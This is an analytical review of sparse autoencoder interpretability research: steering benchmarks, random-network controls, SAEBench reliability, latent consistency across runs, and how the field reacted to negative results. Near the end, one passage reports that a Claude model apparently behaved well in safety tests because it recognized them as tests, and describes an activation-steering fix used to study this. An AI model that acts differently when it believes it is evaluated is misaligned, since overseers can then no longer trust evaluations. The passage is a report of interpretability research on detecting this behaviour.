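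Finally, they dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with an output score below 0.001, then kept the 50 best remaining pairs. They steered with each latent at 20 strengths on 20 instructions. For each latent, they repeatedly chose a strength using some of the instructions and scored it on the rest. They describe choosing a strength for each latent as a change from AxBench, but Wu and colleagues had also done this, with fewer instructions.

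On several forums, the selected latents steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline. The paper shows its averages only in charts, but LoRA had originally scored 0.602 and 0.580 on Gemma 2 9B, three to four times the original SAE scores. Prompting still did better than the SAEs, and LoReFT's original scores of 0.777 and 0.764 were higher than LoRA's.

The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it sounds because the two methods steered toward different concepts. AxBench had trained LoRA on Neuronpedia's often complicated labels, while the new test used simple tags such as "dinosaur". Prompting also scored higher on the tags than on Neuronpedia's labels, so the new concepts were probably easier. LoRA might have scored higher on them too, but Jørgensen and Hansen did not retrain it. They also did not compute a difference of averages from the tagged posts, which would have shown whether the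 SAE added anything beyond the labeled data.

Easier concepts can explain at most part of the improvement. Steered responses received much lower concept ratings than prompted ones with Neuronpedia's labels, but most of that gap disappeared with the tags. The selected latents also steered better than random ones when both kept their original Neuronpedia labels. The new method therefore seems to have both found latents that are easier to steer with and described them better.

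Removing the output score made the results only slightly worse, so the Danish team found good steering latents mainly by looking at when they were active. Wu and colleagues had tried something similar with no benefit. The results may differ because AxBench needed a latent for every concept, while the new method could keep only the 50 best matches for each forum. The new method also measured activity throughout a post, which may favor latents for a whole subject over latents for a single word.

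The reply supports AxBench's measurements as well. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered with 100 random latents under their Neuronpedia labels, they got results similar to the original ones. They also found problems with the language-model judge. For example, when they amplified a "Spain" latent, the model wrote a code comment in Spanish, and the judge gave it zero for the concept.

No independent group appears to have replicated the Stack Exchange method so far. The researchers tried it themselves on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope's SAEs, but could not steer that model well. The favorable result may therefore depend on Gemma or on how Google trained its SAEs.

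### Other steering results from 2026

Other teams have also stopped relying on labels alone. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the latents whose activity correlates best with a behavior often misses better ones. It suggests also including latents with similar directions, which may be parts of a concept the SAE has split up.

Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, looked for a steering test that doesn't require running the model. They found that how close a latent's direction is to those of its neighbors partly predicts how much amplification it needs. The AUC ranged from 0.61 to 0.82 depending on the setup, and the prediction worked less well in deep layers. For Qwen3 8B, it helped identify which latents could steer the model at all, but not how those latents compared with each other.

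The recent comparison with prompting that is most favorable to steering used many latents at once. In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Morise (2026) tried to make models ask particular kinds of question, such as questions about causes or alternatives. He built each steering direction from example questions, without using feature labels. On Gemma 2 9B with Gemma Scope, steering with 100 latents outperformed prompting for five of the seven kinds of question.

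That result covers one narrow task, and the scoring method favors steering. For each kind of question, Morise reports the best result from 17 strengths and two other settings, apparently measured on the same topics used for the final score. The method also needed more than 10,000 example questions of each kind, while AxBench's simple baselines used 144 examples per concept. Both this method and the Stack Exchange method depend on labeled examples, which SAEs are supposed to save researchers from collecting.

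### How shared labels can bias results in either direction

Shared labels made SAEs look worse on AxBench because the benchmark scored each latent by whether steering with it produced what its label described.

The direction of the bias depends on what researchers do when a latent fails. Suppose only four in ten latents have the effect their labels suggest. A researcher who wants a striking demonstration can try five latents and show the best one, with a 92 percent chance that at least one works, which makes the SAE look better than its average latent. A benchmark that assigns one latent to each concept would record failures for six in ten concepts, understating how well the SAE works for a user who tests several latents first. Neither result would measure how well SAEs can steer when researchers choose latents carefully and fix the concepts in advance.

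The labels don't explain all of AxBench's result. Prompting still outperformed SAE steering after both attempts to choose better latents, and the latents that could not produce their concepts are a limitation of SAEs for steering. But the original scores measured SAEs together with automatic labels and a rule for choosing latents. Google DeepMind's team counted those scores as evidence about SAEs in March 2025, two months before Arad and colleagues showed how much the choice of latents mattered.

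Both groups that challenged AxBench used Gemma Scope too, so neither had to train an SAE. Jørgensen and Hansen developed their method on a consumer graphics card, which could run the whole procedure for some forums.

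## Random controls and the reliability of shared benchmarks

Most evidence that SAE latents are interpretable comes from label scores, which measure how well a short description predicts where a latent is active. A score can be high because the language model learned a concept that the SAE then found, because the text contains patterns that any network would pass along, or because the test is easy. A random control helps to tell these explanations apart by repeating the test on a network that has learned nothing, where any score must come from something other than learning.

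Suppose latents from a trained model score 0.85 on average. If latents from a randomized copy of the model average 0.50, which is what guessing would score, the 0.85 is good evidence that training produced the structure the SAE found. If they average 0.83, the 0.85 is almost no evidence of that, even though some individual latents may match their labels perfectly.

### SAEs on language models with random weights

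In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues compared their one-layer model with a randomized copy as a control. Label scores differed clearly between the two. Many latents from the randomized copy each responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature".

In January 2025, Heap, Lawson and colleagues extended the control to much larger models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and randomized each in three ways. The first version used the weights EleutherAI saved before training began. For the second, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. The third did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input.

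The team also built a control that should fail completely. They replaced each token's input vector in the trained model with fresh noise every time the token appeared. The word "papers" then had a different vector at each occurrence, so no latent could learn to recognize it.

For each version, the team trained TopK SAEs on 100 million tokens, with 32 active latents per token. A Llama model labeled 100 randomly chosen latents from each SAE, and the team scored the labels with EleutherAI's fuzzing test. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. In the smallest model, the randomized versions scored lower than the trained one, which fits the 2023 result. Reconstruction scores were broadly similar for trained and randomized models. Training the SAEs on ten times as much text made little difference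 in the two models where the team tried it.

A simplified calculation shows how a random network can produce interpretable latents. Suppose an input vector is a sparse combination of concept directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z is a list of mostly zero amounts. A layer that multiplies x by a random matrix W gives:

Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z

The random layer changes the directions from D to WD but leaves the sparse amounts z unchanged. An SAE can therefore find much the same pattern after the layer as before it. Real layers are not purely linear, but Heap and colleagues found in toy experiments that small random networks also preserved this sparse structure and perhaps strengthened it. They left open whether this explains their results on language models.

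### The single-token reply

Interpretability researchers who discussed the paper accepted its results, but several attributed them to the labeling test. SAEs on random models still learn latents that respond to one token, and these are the easiest latents to label. For example, the label "the word papers" almost perfectly predicts where a latent that responds to that word is active.

The examples in the paper fit this reply. Sampled latents from the randomized 6.9-billion-parameter models responded to "trainers", "small", "tasks" and the fragment "lat". Another responded to "Stark" in "Starkville" and "Tony Stark", although its label described people or entities with authority over something.

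Heap and colleagues had also measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens:

entropy = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

Here p_i is the share of the latent's total activity that falls on token i. A latent that responds only to "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Latents from randomized models had lower entropy than those from trained models. Entropy rose from early to late layers in trained models but not in randomized ones. This rise is expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. Only the trained models had latents with both high entropy and good label scores.

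The reply therefore shows that SAEs on trained models find structure that random models lack, but it is a poor defense of average label scores. The average hides this difference because it gives a latent for "papers" the same weight as one for a legal argument. Heap and colleagues made the same distinction when they argued that high average scores are not enough to show that SAEs learn something from trained models. They did not claim that SAEs learn nothing from them.

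### What SAEBench measures

Label scores are also part of SAEBench, the standard set of SAE benchmarks. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), who developed it at MATS, argued that researchers relied too heavily on measures of sparsity and reconstruction. SAEBench's eight measures cover more of what users want from an SAE.

| Measure | Test |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Insert the SAE's reconstruction and see how much worse the model predicts text |
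| Automated interpretability | Label a latent, then use the label to predict where it is active |
| Sparse probing | Classify text by a known concept using one or a few latents |
| Absorption | Check whether a "starts with S" latent misses some words because other latents cover them |
| Unlearning | Suppress latents to remove dangerous biology knowledge but keep other knowledge |
| RAVEL | Change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, but not a related one, such as its language |
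| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Turn off gender latents to correct a profession classifier that relies on gender |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Turn off the latents for one class and see whether only that class's classifier gets worse |

The team trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order. They also evaluated SAEs from Gemma Scope. Anyone with a new design could compare it with these SAEs without training those SAEs themselves, and could browse the results on Neuronpedia. Running all eight measures on one SAE takes about 110 minutes on an RTX 3090, a gaming graphics card, after 152 minutes of setup that later SAEs can reuse.

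Karvonen and colleagues found that better reconstruction did not reliably bring better results on other measures. Matryoshka SAEs, which use nested dictionaries, reconstructed activations slightly worse than the best designs but led on five of the eight measures at typical sparsity levels. Most other designs got worse at separating concepts as their dictionaries grew. The Matryoshka advantage on SCR did not appear in Pythia-160M, possibly because such a small model represents professions and similar concepts weakly. The team also noted that methods without SAEs did better on several of the tasks, which they had kept for comparing SAEs with one another.

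### Artificial data with known features

Researchers can check an SAE's dictionary directly if they create the activations themselves. Anton Korznikov and colleagues did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026). Each artificial activation vector had 100 entries and combined about 20 of 3,200 known directions. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20 to match the true structure. The researchers compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

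In the more realistic version, some features were far more common than others. All four SAE designs explained 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the true features, while Matryoshka, JumpReLU and BatchTopK recovered only 7 to 9 percent. (BatchTopK fixes the average number of active latents over a batch of tokens instead of the number on each token.) All four designs found mainly the most common features.

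The frequencies explain much of the gap between the two scores. A feature's chance of being active ranged from about 3 in a million to 6 in 100, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale of 4.3 powers of ten. The most common fraction q of the features therefore accounts for this share of all activity:

share = 1 − 10^(−4.3q)

The share is 59 percent for the top 9 percent of features and less than 1 percent for the rarer half, so an SAE can miss that entire half with hardly any effect on its reconstruction. This is worrying for safety research, where an important concept may be very rare.

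In the simpler version, where all features were equally common, BatchTopK explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. JumpReLU and Matryoshka did similarly badly. TopK recovered 99.9 percent of the features, so the task was solvable, but you could not tell from good reconstruction which SAEs had solved it.

Recovery rates on this data may not carry over to language models, because 20 active features in only 100 dimensions interfere strongly with one another. For random directions, the typical interference from 19 other features of equal strength is √19/√100, or 44 percent of the signal. With 100 active features in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, it would be about 21 percent. Real features also occur together in patterns that the artificial data leaves out, and Korznikov and colleagues expect those patterns to make recovery harder.

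SAEs did better on another artificial dataset, SynthSAEBench, which includes such patterns. Chanin matched the latents of 35 SAEs with the dataset's true features, and nearly all the SAEs had average cosine similarities between 0.56 and 0.79. The two studies scored recovery differently, but the contrast suggests that the result depends heavily on how researchers build the data.

### SAEs with random parts

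Korznikov and colleagues then ran controls on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B that kept the language model intact and randomized part of the SAE. One control fixed the decoder directions at random values and trained the rest. Another fixed the encoder weights, which determine what each latent responds to, and trained only the thresholds and the decoder. In a "soft-frozen" control, the decoder directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

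| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Random decoder | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance (JumpReLU, L0 160) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Label score (BatchTopK, L0 160) | 0.90 | 0.88 | Not given in the main text | About 30% of latents above 0.7 |
| Probing with one latent (BatchTopK, L0 225) | 0.70 | Within 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| RAVEL (BatchTopK, L0 160 and above) | 0.72 to 0.74 | Up to 0.78 | 0.57 to 0.62 | 0.63 at L0 160 |

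The study's headline claim is that its random baselines match fully trained SAEs. That is mostly true of the soft-frozen control, which is much less random than it sounds. Let d be a latent's random starting direction and f a useful direction at right angles to it, both of unit length. The latent may then move to:

v = 0.8d + 0.6f

This vector has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point, but it also has a similarity of 0.6 with f. In 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A soft-frozen latent can therefore learn a great deal, and this limit doesn't apply to its encoder.

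The controls with fully random parts are more informative. They did clearly worse than trained SAEs on reconstruction and RAVEL, so those measures reflect some learning, but probing scores reflect hardly any. An SAE with random decoder directions scored as well on probing as a trained one, though its encoder could still learn to detect concepts. Even an SAE with a random encoder scored 0.65, about what Karvonen and colleagues report for raw entries of the residual stream at the same layer. With more than 70,000 latents to choose from, a researcher is likely to find one that happens to correlate with the concept.

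Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing how researchers evaluate SAEs, not SAEs themselves. They suggest that anyone proposing a new design should show that it clearly beats these controls. This is a sensible minimum. The test would be stricter if researchers reported each control separately instead of only the one that comes closest.

### Which benchmark measures failed

A benchmark can also be unreliable in ways unrelated to random controls, such as giving the same SAE a different score on each run. Chanin tested for this and two other problems in his May 2026 audit of SAEBench.

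He first ran the measures five times on one released Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed used in the evaluation. For comparing two SAEs that researchers have each scored once, he calculated the smallest reliable difference from the standard deviation s of the repeated scores:

smallest reliable difference ≈ 3.93 × s

When the test turned off 50 latents, TPP had an average score of 0.094 and a standard deviation of 0.021. The scores of two SAEs would have to differ by 0.083, almost as much as the average score, for the difference to be meaningful. For the most consistent measures, this threshold was below 0.01.

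Chanin next trained new SAEs and scored them repeatedly during training. A useful measure should generally rise as an SAE learns, but TPP fell for every SAE when the test turned off 50 or more latents. SCR fell with 500 latents turned off, and for two of four SAEs it fell even with 10. Karvonen and colleagues had also tracked scores during training and reported slow improvement on many measures, but they tracked only two SAEs.

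The third test used the artificial SynthSAEBench data. Chanin built a perfect SAE from the true features and compared it with the 35 trained ones. With 10 latents turned off, SCR ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of them. Across the trained SAEs, the rank correlation between SCR and true quality was 0.65 with 10 latents turned off, −0.31 with 50 and −0.64 with 500. Karvonen and colleagues had emphasized results for 20 latents, which is between 10, where SCR works fairly well, and 50, where it is misleading. TPP's correlation with true quality was −0.03 at 10 latents. Chanin advises researchers to stop using both metrics.

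Matryoshka SAEs had led on five measures, including TPP and SCR. The case for the design, which Google DeepMind used in Gemma Scope 2, is therefore weaker than SAEBench's results suggested. Their large lead on absorption, which Chanin did not audit, still supports it.

Small improvements are even harder to detect. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, each from three random starting points. Only seven of 34 scores reliably separated the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several others, including single-latent probing, a different variant won from each starting point, so designers who ran the benchmark once could easily have mistaken random variation for an improvement.

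The most reliable measure of practical quality was a newer form of probing that uses 113 datasets, whereas SAEBench's original version used only five. The datasets come from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which had found little use for SAEs as classifiers.

### Whether repeated training finds the same latents

In early 2025, Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points shared only about 30 percent of their latents, according to Chanin. A label or steering result for one latent may therefore describe something that another run would not learn. We would expect more overlap if SAEs uncover the concepts a model uses.

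In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026), Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues studied how agreement depends on the amount of training data. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. An algorithm matched each latent in the smaller run to a distinct latent in the reference so that the total similarity was as high as possible. They ran it once on encoder directions and once on decoder directions. A latent had a consistent partner if both runs of the algorithm matched it to the same reference latent, and a close match if both similarities were also above 0.7.

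| Training tokens | BatchTopK: consistent partner | BatchTopK: close match | ReLU: consistent partner | ReLU: close match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 76% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 83% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 85% | 47% |

These results are for Gemma 2 2B. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens, when only 2 percent of the BatchTopK latents had a close match. Even when a latent had a consistent partner, this was often weak evidence that the two latents represented the same concept. For example, one latent in a small ReLU run had a label about cancer and medical research, but its partner in the reference had one about mathematical expressions and code.

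Fully independent runs might agree even less. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues show, both latents have the same index. Latents have no natural order, so such matches would almost never happen by chance in dictionaries this large. The runs probably began from the same random weights, which would have given each latent a matching latent in the other run before training started. Korznikov and colleagues had also observed that decoder directions tend to stay near their starting points.

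The data study by Ghosh and colleagues adds to the doubts about label scores. It compared random samples of activations with samples chosen to be as different from one another as possible. Selecting for diversity favored unusually large activations and produced worse reconstructions, but it gave higher label scores in 79 percent of comparisons. SAEs trained on less data also sometimes had higher label scores than the reference. A designer who aimed for the highest label score could end up training on less representative data.

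Ghosh and colleagues cite 2026 work by Gerasimov and others that allows a more hopeful reading of the disagreement between runs. It found that latents that change from run to run contribute little to reconstruction or prediction. These latents also cluster in small regions of activation space that reappear across runs. Two SAEs could therefore represent the same plane of related meanings but divide it along different axes. Researchers could then still trust the region as a unit of analysis, but not the individual latent and its label.

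Even within a single SAE, a latent may respond to one wording of a sentence and not another. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and checked whether latents stayed active when the text was paraphrased. For rare latents, the chance of staying active fell from 65 to 50 percent as k rose from 32 to 128. Dictionary width made little difference. With a larger k, more latents sit close to the cutoff, where a small change in wording can push them below it. Some latents should turn off, because they respond to particular words that a paraphrase removes. But this is another case in which latents became less dependable as reconstruction improved.

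### Whether cost explains the delay

Few of these tests could have used released SAEs alone. The table gives rough compute estimates based on the earlier assumptions about chip speed, except for the partly random SAEs, where it uses the reported 12 hours per SAE on one A100 chip.

| Study | Published | Were released SAEs enough? | Rough cost of new training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heap and colleagues | January 2025 | No | 160 chip-hours for all versions of the largest model |
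| *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* | February 2026 | No | 720 chip-hours for three designs, their controls and five sparsity levels at one layer |
| Chanin | May 2026 | For the repeated-scoring test only | Up to 140 chip-hours to produce the Gemma activations, plus SAE training |
| Huang and colleagues | September 2026 | For measuring the problem, but not for finding its cause | Under an hour for the 27 main GPT-2 SAEs |
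| Ghosh and colleagues | October 2026 | No | About 8 chip-hours per 500-million-token SAE with 16,384 latents |

At $1.20 to $2.00 per chip-hour, the largest of these figures would cost about $860 to $1,440. That could stop a student without a budget, but it is only about a tenth of a MATS scholar's computing allowance in 2026. Cost probably explains why researchers ran these tests on small models and a few layers, but it explains the dates much less well.

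Heap and colleagues at Bristol published in the same month as AxBench, although they had to train every SAE themselves and AxBench could use released ones. They did not need Gemma Scope, and Bricken and colleagues had shown the basic control 15 months earlier. Free software mattered more to their work than released SAEs, since they based their training code on EleutherAI's sparsify and their scoring on delphi, whose cheaper methods had appeared only six months before. Korznikov and colleagues similarly trained with dictionary_learning and used tests from SAEBench.

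The later delays are harder to attribute to missing tools, since researchers already had the SAEs, the software and an affordable way to run the simpler checks. The partly random SAEs came 11 months after the SAEBench paper. Chanin's repeated-scoring test came 14 months after it and needed only a released SAE. Five complete runs of SAEBench, including setup, would take about 22 hours on the gaming card that Karvonen and colleagues used. The delay in Chanin's test on artificial data is easier to explain, because he and Adrià Garriga-Alonso had released SynthSAEBench only that February.

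## Whether publication and adoption followed the evidence

Several tests of SAEs came a year or more after researchers could have run them. A count of the papers published in the meantime should show whether most were favorable demonstrations. Nobody appears to have published a count that sorts SAE papers by whether they included a test the SAEs could have failed, but two surveys give partial evidence.

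### Existing counts

Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies that had appeared by October 12, 2026. They started with 199 records from Google Scholar, the ACL Anthology (an archive of language-processing papers) and similar sources, and removed duplicates and studies outside their scope.

| Main topic | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to October 12 |
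|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE design | 1 | 5 | 12 | 10 |
| Methods for studying latents | 0 | 4 | 13 | 16 |
| Circuits and reasoning | 0 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| Safety and alignment | 0 | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| Knowledge and retrieval | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Linguistic structure | 0 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Text analysis | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Speech and multimodal models | 0 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| Total | 1 | 18 | 53 | 66 |

The 2026 total had passed the 2025 total by October, so publication did not collapse after Google DeepMind's March 2025 post. But Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that the table is not a growth curve. They date each study by the version they cite, so a preprint later published at a conference is counted in the conference year. For example, they list the random-model study by Heap and colleagues under 2026, although it appeared in January 2025. The totals could therefore keep rising for a year or more after researchers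 stopped starting SAE projects.

The share of studies mainly about SAE design fell from 28 percent in 2024 to 23 percent in 2025 and 15 percent in 2026. We would expect this decline if researchers had taken Smith and colleagues' advice to do less hill-climbing. But with so few studies, the drop from 2025 to 2026 could easily be chance.

The survey can't show how much of the literature is critical. Lamsiyah and colleagues do not cite AxBench, SAEBench or the March 2025 post, which are among the most important works for that question. They also code each study by its SAE design, its use of the latents and its language task, so a study that compares latents with a linear probe can get the same codes as one that only describes latents.

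The second survey, *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), covers explainability research in general. It used a language model to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers from the 2023 and 2024 editions of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. It found that 77 percent of the papers proposed a new method and 31 percent were about concept-based explanations, a category that includes SAEs. Only 11 percent included a study with human users. The submission deadline for the latest of these papers was in May 2024, two months before Google DeepMind announced Gemma Scope, so the field's preference for new methods predates the large free suites.

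*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, says that researchers often fail to compare their methods adequately with baselines such as random activations or individual neurons. This is an informed judgment about the whole field, but the review does not count how many studies have this problem.

### A count that would answer the question

A better count would start with a random sample of papers that cite Gemma Scope and use its SAEs. Two people, following rules written in advance, would independently decide whether each paper's main experiment could have counted against SAEs. *Position* (2026), a separate paper about causal claims in interpretability, did something similar on a small scale, using two human coders to record whether each of 30 papers stated its assumptions.

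Suppose the coders classify 30 papers out of 200 as adversarial. The share is 15 percent, and the usual 95 percent margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 200) ≈ 0.05

The true share would then probably be between 10 and 20 percent. To judge whether that is low, the coders would also need a sample of papers that use linear probes or steering vectors. If 50 of 200 such papers were adversarial, the gap would be 10 points, with a margin of:

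1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 200 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 200) ≈ 0.08

Samples of this size could therefore detect a gap of 10 points but not one of 5.

Coding mistakes could do more damage than sampling error. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of their language model's answers by hand and agreed with 22 of them, or 88 percent. If coders misjudged 12 percent of adversarial papers and 12 percent of the others, a true share of 15 percent would look like this:

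0.88 × 0.15 + 0.12 × 0.85 ≈ 0.23

A larger sample would not correct this error. Most papers are confirmatory, so miscoding even a small fraction of them as adversarial adds many false cases to the adversarial count.

The sample would also miss some of the work most critical of SAEs, because Heap and colleagues had to train their own SAEs and Google DeepMind published its results on forums. Including such studies would require a second sample of papers and posts that don't use released SAEs.

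A low share, even if accurate, would not prove bias. Researchers normally use an established method far more often than they test it, and presumably few papers that use linear probes test whether they work. Studies also differ greatly in size. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* covered 113 datasets, while a demonstration may depend on a single latent. Nobody can tell from a sample of published papers how many unfavorable results researchers never submitted.

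Measuring change over time would be more informative. From February 2025, papers that used an SAE to detect a known concept had good reason to include a linear probe as a baseline. If the share of these papers with a linear probe had not risen by 2026, it would be hard to argue that publication was following the evidence.

The coders should also record how many settings each team tried, because a favorable result can depend on small choices. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a 2026 study of how Gemma 2 2B judges the sentiment of a text. Its method improved the model's score by 37 points with one prompt wording and by 3 points with another. The team reported both results, but a team that had tried only the first wording would have had only the large gain to report.

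Besides *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, leading conferences accepted several other papers unfavorable to SAEs. NeurIPS accepted a 2025 paper arguing that parts of the model's own MLPs are nearly as interpretable as SAE latents. ICLR published the study by Heap and colleagues in 2026, more than a year after the preprint. ICML accepted a paper in 2026 questioning whether SAEs find "reasoning" features.

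Some researchers published work that used SAEs and later work that questioned them. In March 2025, Galichin and colleagues used SAEs to interpret reasoning in language models. Five of the seven authors later worked on *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, which found that partly random SAEs did well on several standard tests.

### Who reported the early negative results

Potts claims in *Methodological disaster zone*, his annotated song about SAEs, that most negative evaluations had little influence until influential insiders criticized the method. Outsiders did raise doubts early. *Mechanistic?* (2024) quotes Shauli Ravfogel's 2023 complaint that a post on autoencoders had ignored earlier work with similar findings. Ravfogel strongly suspected that many of those findings did not require the autoencoder.

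Experiments supporting such doubts came later. Besides those already described, Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a November 2024 study in which O'Brien and colleagues amplified a latent to make a model refuse more requests and found that this could harm the model's unrelated abilities.

| Date | Finding or statement | Did a member of the Gemma Scope team take part? |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Potts warns that the convergence on SAEs is premature | No |
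| September 2024 | Chaudhary and Geiger find that neurons separate geography facts better than latents | No |
| October 2024 | Farrell and colleagues find that unlearning with SAEs does more harm than an existing method | Yes |
| November 2024 | O'Brien and colleagues find side effects of steering refusal | No |
| December 2024 | Nanda gives a talk on the evidence for SAEs and their biggest problems | Yes |
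| January 2025 | AxBench finds that prompting steers better than SAEs | No |
| January 2025 | Heap and colleagues find similar label scores for trained and random models | No |
| February 2025 | *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* finds no consistent gain in classification | Yes |
| March 2025 | Smith and colleagues report that SAEs lost to linear probes and lower the priority of SAE research | Yes |

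All seven experiments in the table appeared within about seven months, and four came from teams with no member of the Gemma Scope group. The outside results and the March post appeared so close together that the dates alone aren't enough to settle Potts's claim.

Insiders changed their thinking before all the outside results were out. Nanda gave his December 2024 talk before AxBench and the random-model study appeared. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) dated the change in his team's thinking to the middle of 2024. The team had spent the first half of that year improving reconstruction scores, and he thought he had learned little from it. The work became more productive when the team started asking what it could do with SAEs.

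If this recollection is accurate, Nanda's team began to change course mainly because of its own work. That fits part of Potts's claim, since critics outside the company did not start the change. It fits less well with his account of a sudden shift in the field, because the best-known insider had been changing course for months before the announcement.

Outside evidence did influence insiders somewhat. Smith and colleagues considered AxBench in their March decision, and Chanin later cited it as one reason he suspected that the usual measures overstated SAE quality and needed an audit. Potts's observation may have been truer of junior researchers, but nobody surveyed them at the time.

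Some readers may have discounted outside critics for reasons other than prestige. Atticus Geiger, who ran the September 2024 comparison, developed distributed alignment search with Potts, who helped create AxBench. Two of the four outside experiments therefore came from people with a stake in a rival method. A skeptical reader could reasonably have waited for confirmation, but should have been equally careful with favorable results from the companies that developed SAEs.

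### Reactions to the March 2025 post

The comments under the post are the best public record of how researchers reacted. They include detailed disagreements, even among researchers at Google DeepMind. One team member had already moved from mechanistic interpretability to other work on model internals and evaluations. He thought SAEs were still underperforming relative to how much the field had invested in them, even after Anthropic's new results with cross-layer transcoders.

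Another commenter, who like Marks saw SAEs as a kind of clustering, expected them to be useful for suggesting hypotheses. He was less sure that they did this better than methods that use only a model's outputs, or methods that do not need expensive training first.

Marks argued that the lesson from a strong baseline depends on the kind of baseline. If searching the training data by meaning works as well as an SAE, people should conclude that the task needed interpretability less than they thought. If a linear probe can also find misleading patterns in a dataset, they should give some of the credit to probing, another way of interpreting the model, instead of to SAEs.

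He also disagreed with the team about where interpretability would be most valuable. He attributed only about 35 percent of its expected value to discovering problems that nobody anticipated. He expected more from cases where people know what they are worried about but can't collect data that isolates it. For example, it may be hard to separate a model that says what it believes from one that says what it thinks people believe. A reader replied that such cases might be rare if researchers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

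None of these commenters simply deferred to Google DeepMind, but people who write long technical comments are more likely than most to have their own views. A student who dropped an SAE project because a famous laboratory had lost interest would probably not have said so in the comments.

Potts thinks the field overreacted. He compares it with post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. Post-training researchers also saw reports that apparent breakthroughs came from contaminated data, but he says they carried on without declaring their field in crisis.

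### The turn to "pragmatic" interpretability

In December 2025, Nanda's team published two posts about a broader change of direction, and Nanda summarized them in his talk. The team had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer models and adopted what he called a more pragmatic vision.

Nanda's first example did not involve SAEs. Anthropic had found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared perfectly behaved in safety tests, apparently because it recognized them as tests. Researchers took the difference in activations between prompts about being tested and prompts about talking to a real user, then subtracted it while the model was running. The model seemed to stop treating the evaluation as a test, so the researchers could measure its behavior again. Nanda argued that a very simple method had solved an important problem.

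His second example was his team's work on SAEs in 2024. He called SAEs "actually pretty great" for suggesting unexpected explanations of a model's behavior, but said steering vectors and linear probes worked better when researchers already knew which concept they were looking for. He now advised researchers to pick a safety goal and a measurable task on current models to serve as a proxy for it. They could follow their curiosity, but after about two weeks they should check whether anything they had found helped with such a task.

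The talk presented no new evidence against SAEs, and some research published since March had been more favorable to them. Arad and colleagues had improved steering by choosing better latents, and Peng and colleagues had argued for using SAEs to discover unknown concepts. The change of strategy in December was therefore based on earlier SAE results and the success of simpler methods.

Anyone who gave up SAEs altogether because of it went further than Nanda did. Potts describes people who became more skeptical of all interpretability, and they were apparently reacting more to the general message than to what Nanda had said about SAEs.

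### Why Google DeepMind released another suite

Less than three weeks after that talk, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2. The technical paper is dated September 16, 2025, so much of the work must have been done before the December turn, though after the March 2025 decision.

McDougall and colleagues present the suite as a response to a "surge of recent work using SAEs" to study model behavior and trace multi-step computations, though they give no figures for the surge. They were also encouraged by the quality of the research that the first suite had made possible. They had a reason to provide new SAEs whether or not they planned to keep improving the method, because researchers who wanted to use it on newer models would otherwise have had to train their own.

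In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the Google DeepMind team acknowledged that it had lowered the priority of fundamental research on SAEs and similar tools, but hoped the suite would still be useful to others. Similarly, in their list of open problems, McDougall and colleagues were less excited about new SAE designs than about analyzing large circuits and debugging strange behavior, such as hallucinations or reasoning that does not match a model's answer.

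They also devoted a section of the list to red-teaming SAEs, including the question of whether researchers can find practical tasks on which to compare SAEs with simple baselines, including methods that never look inside the model. Evidence of this kind had led the team to step back, so the release was consistent with its view of SAEs as an imperfect tool that others might still find useful.

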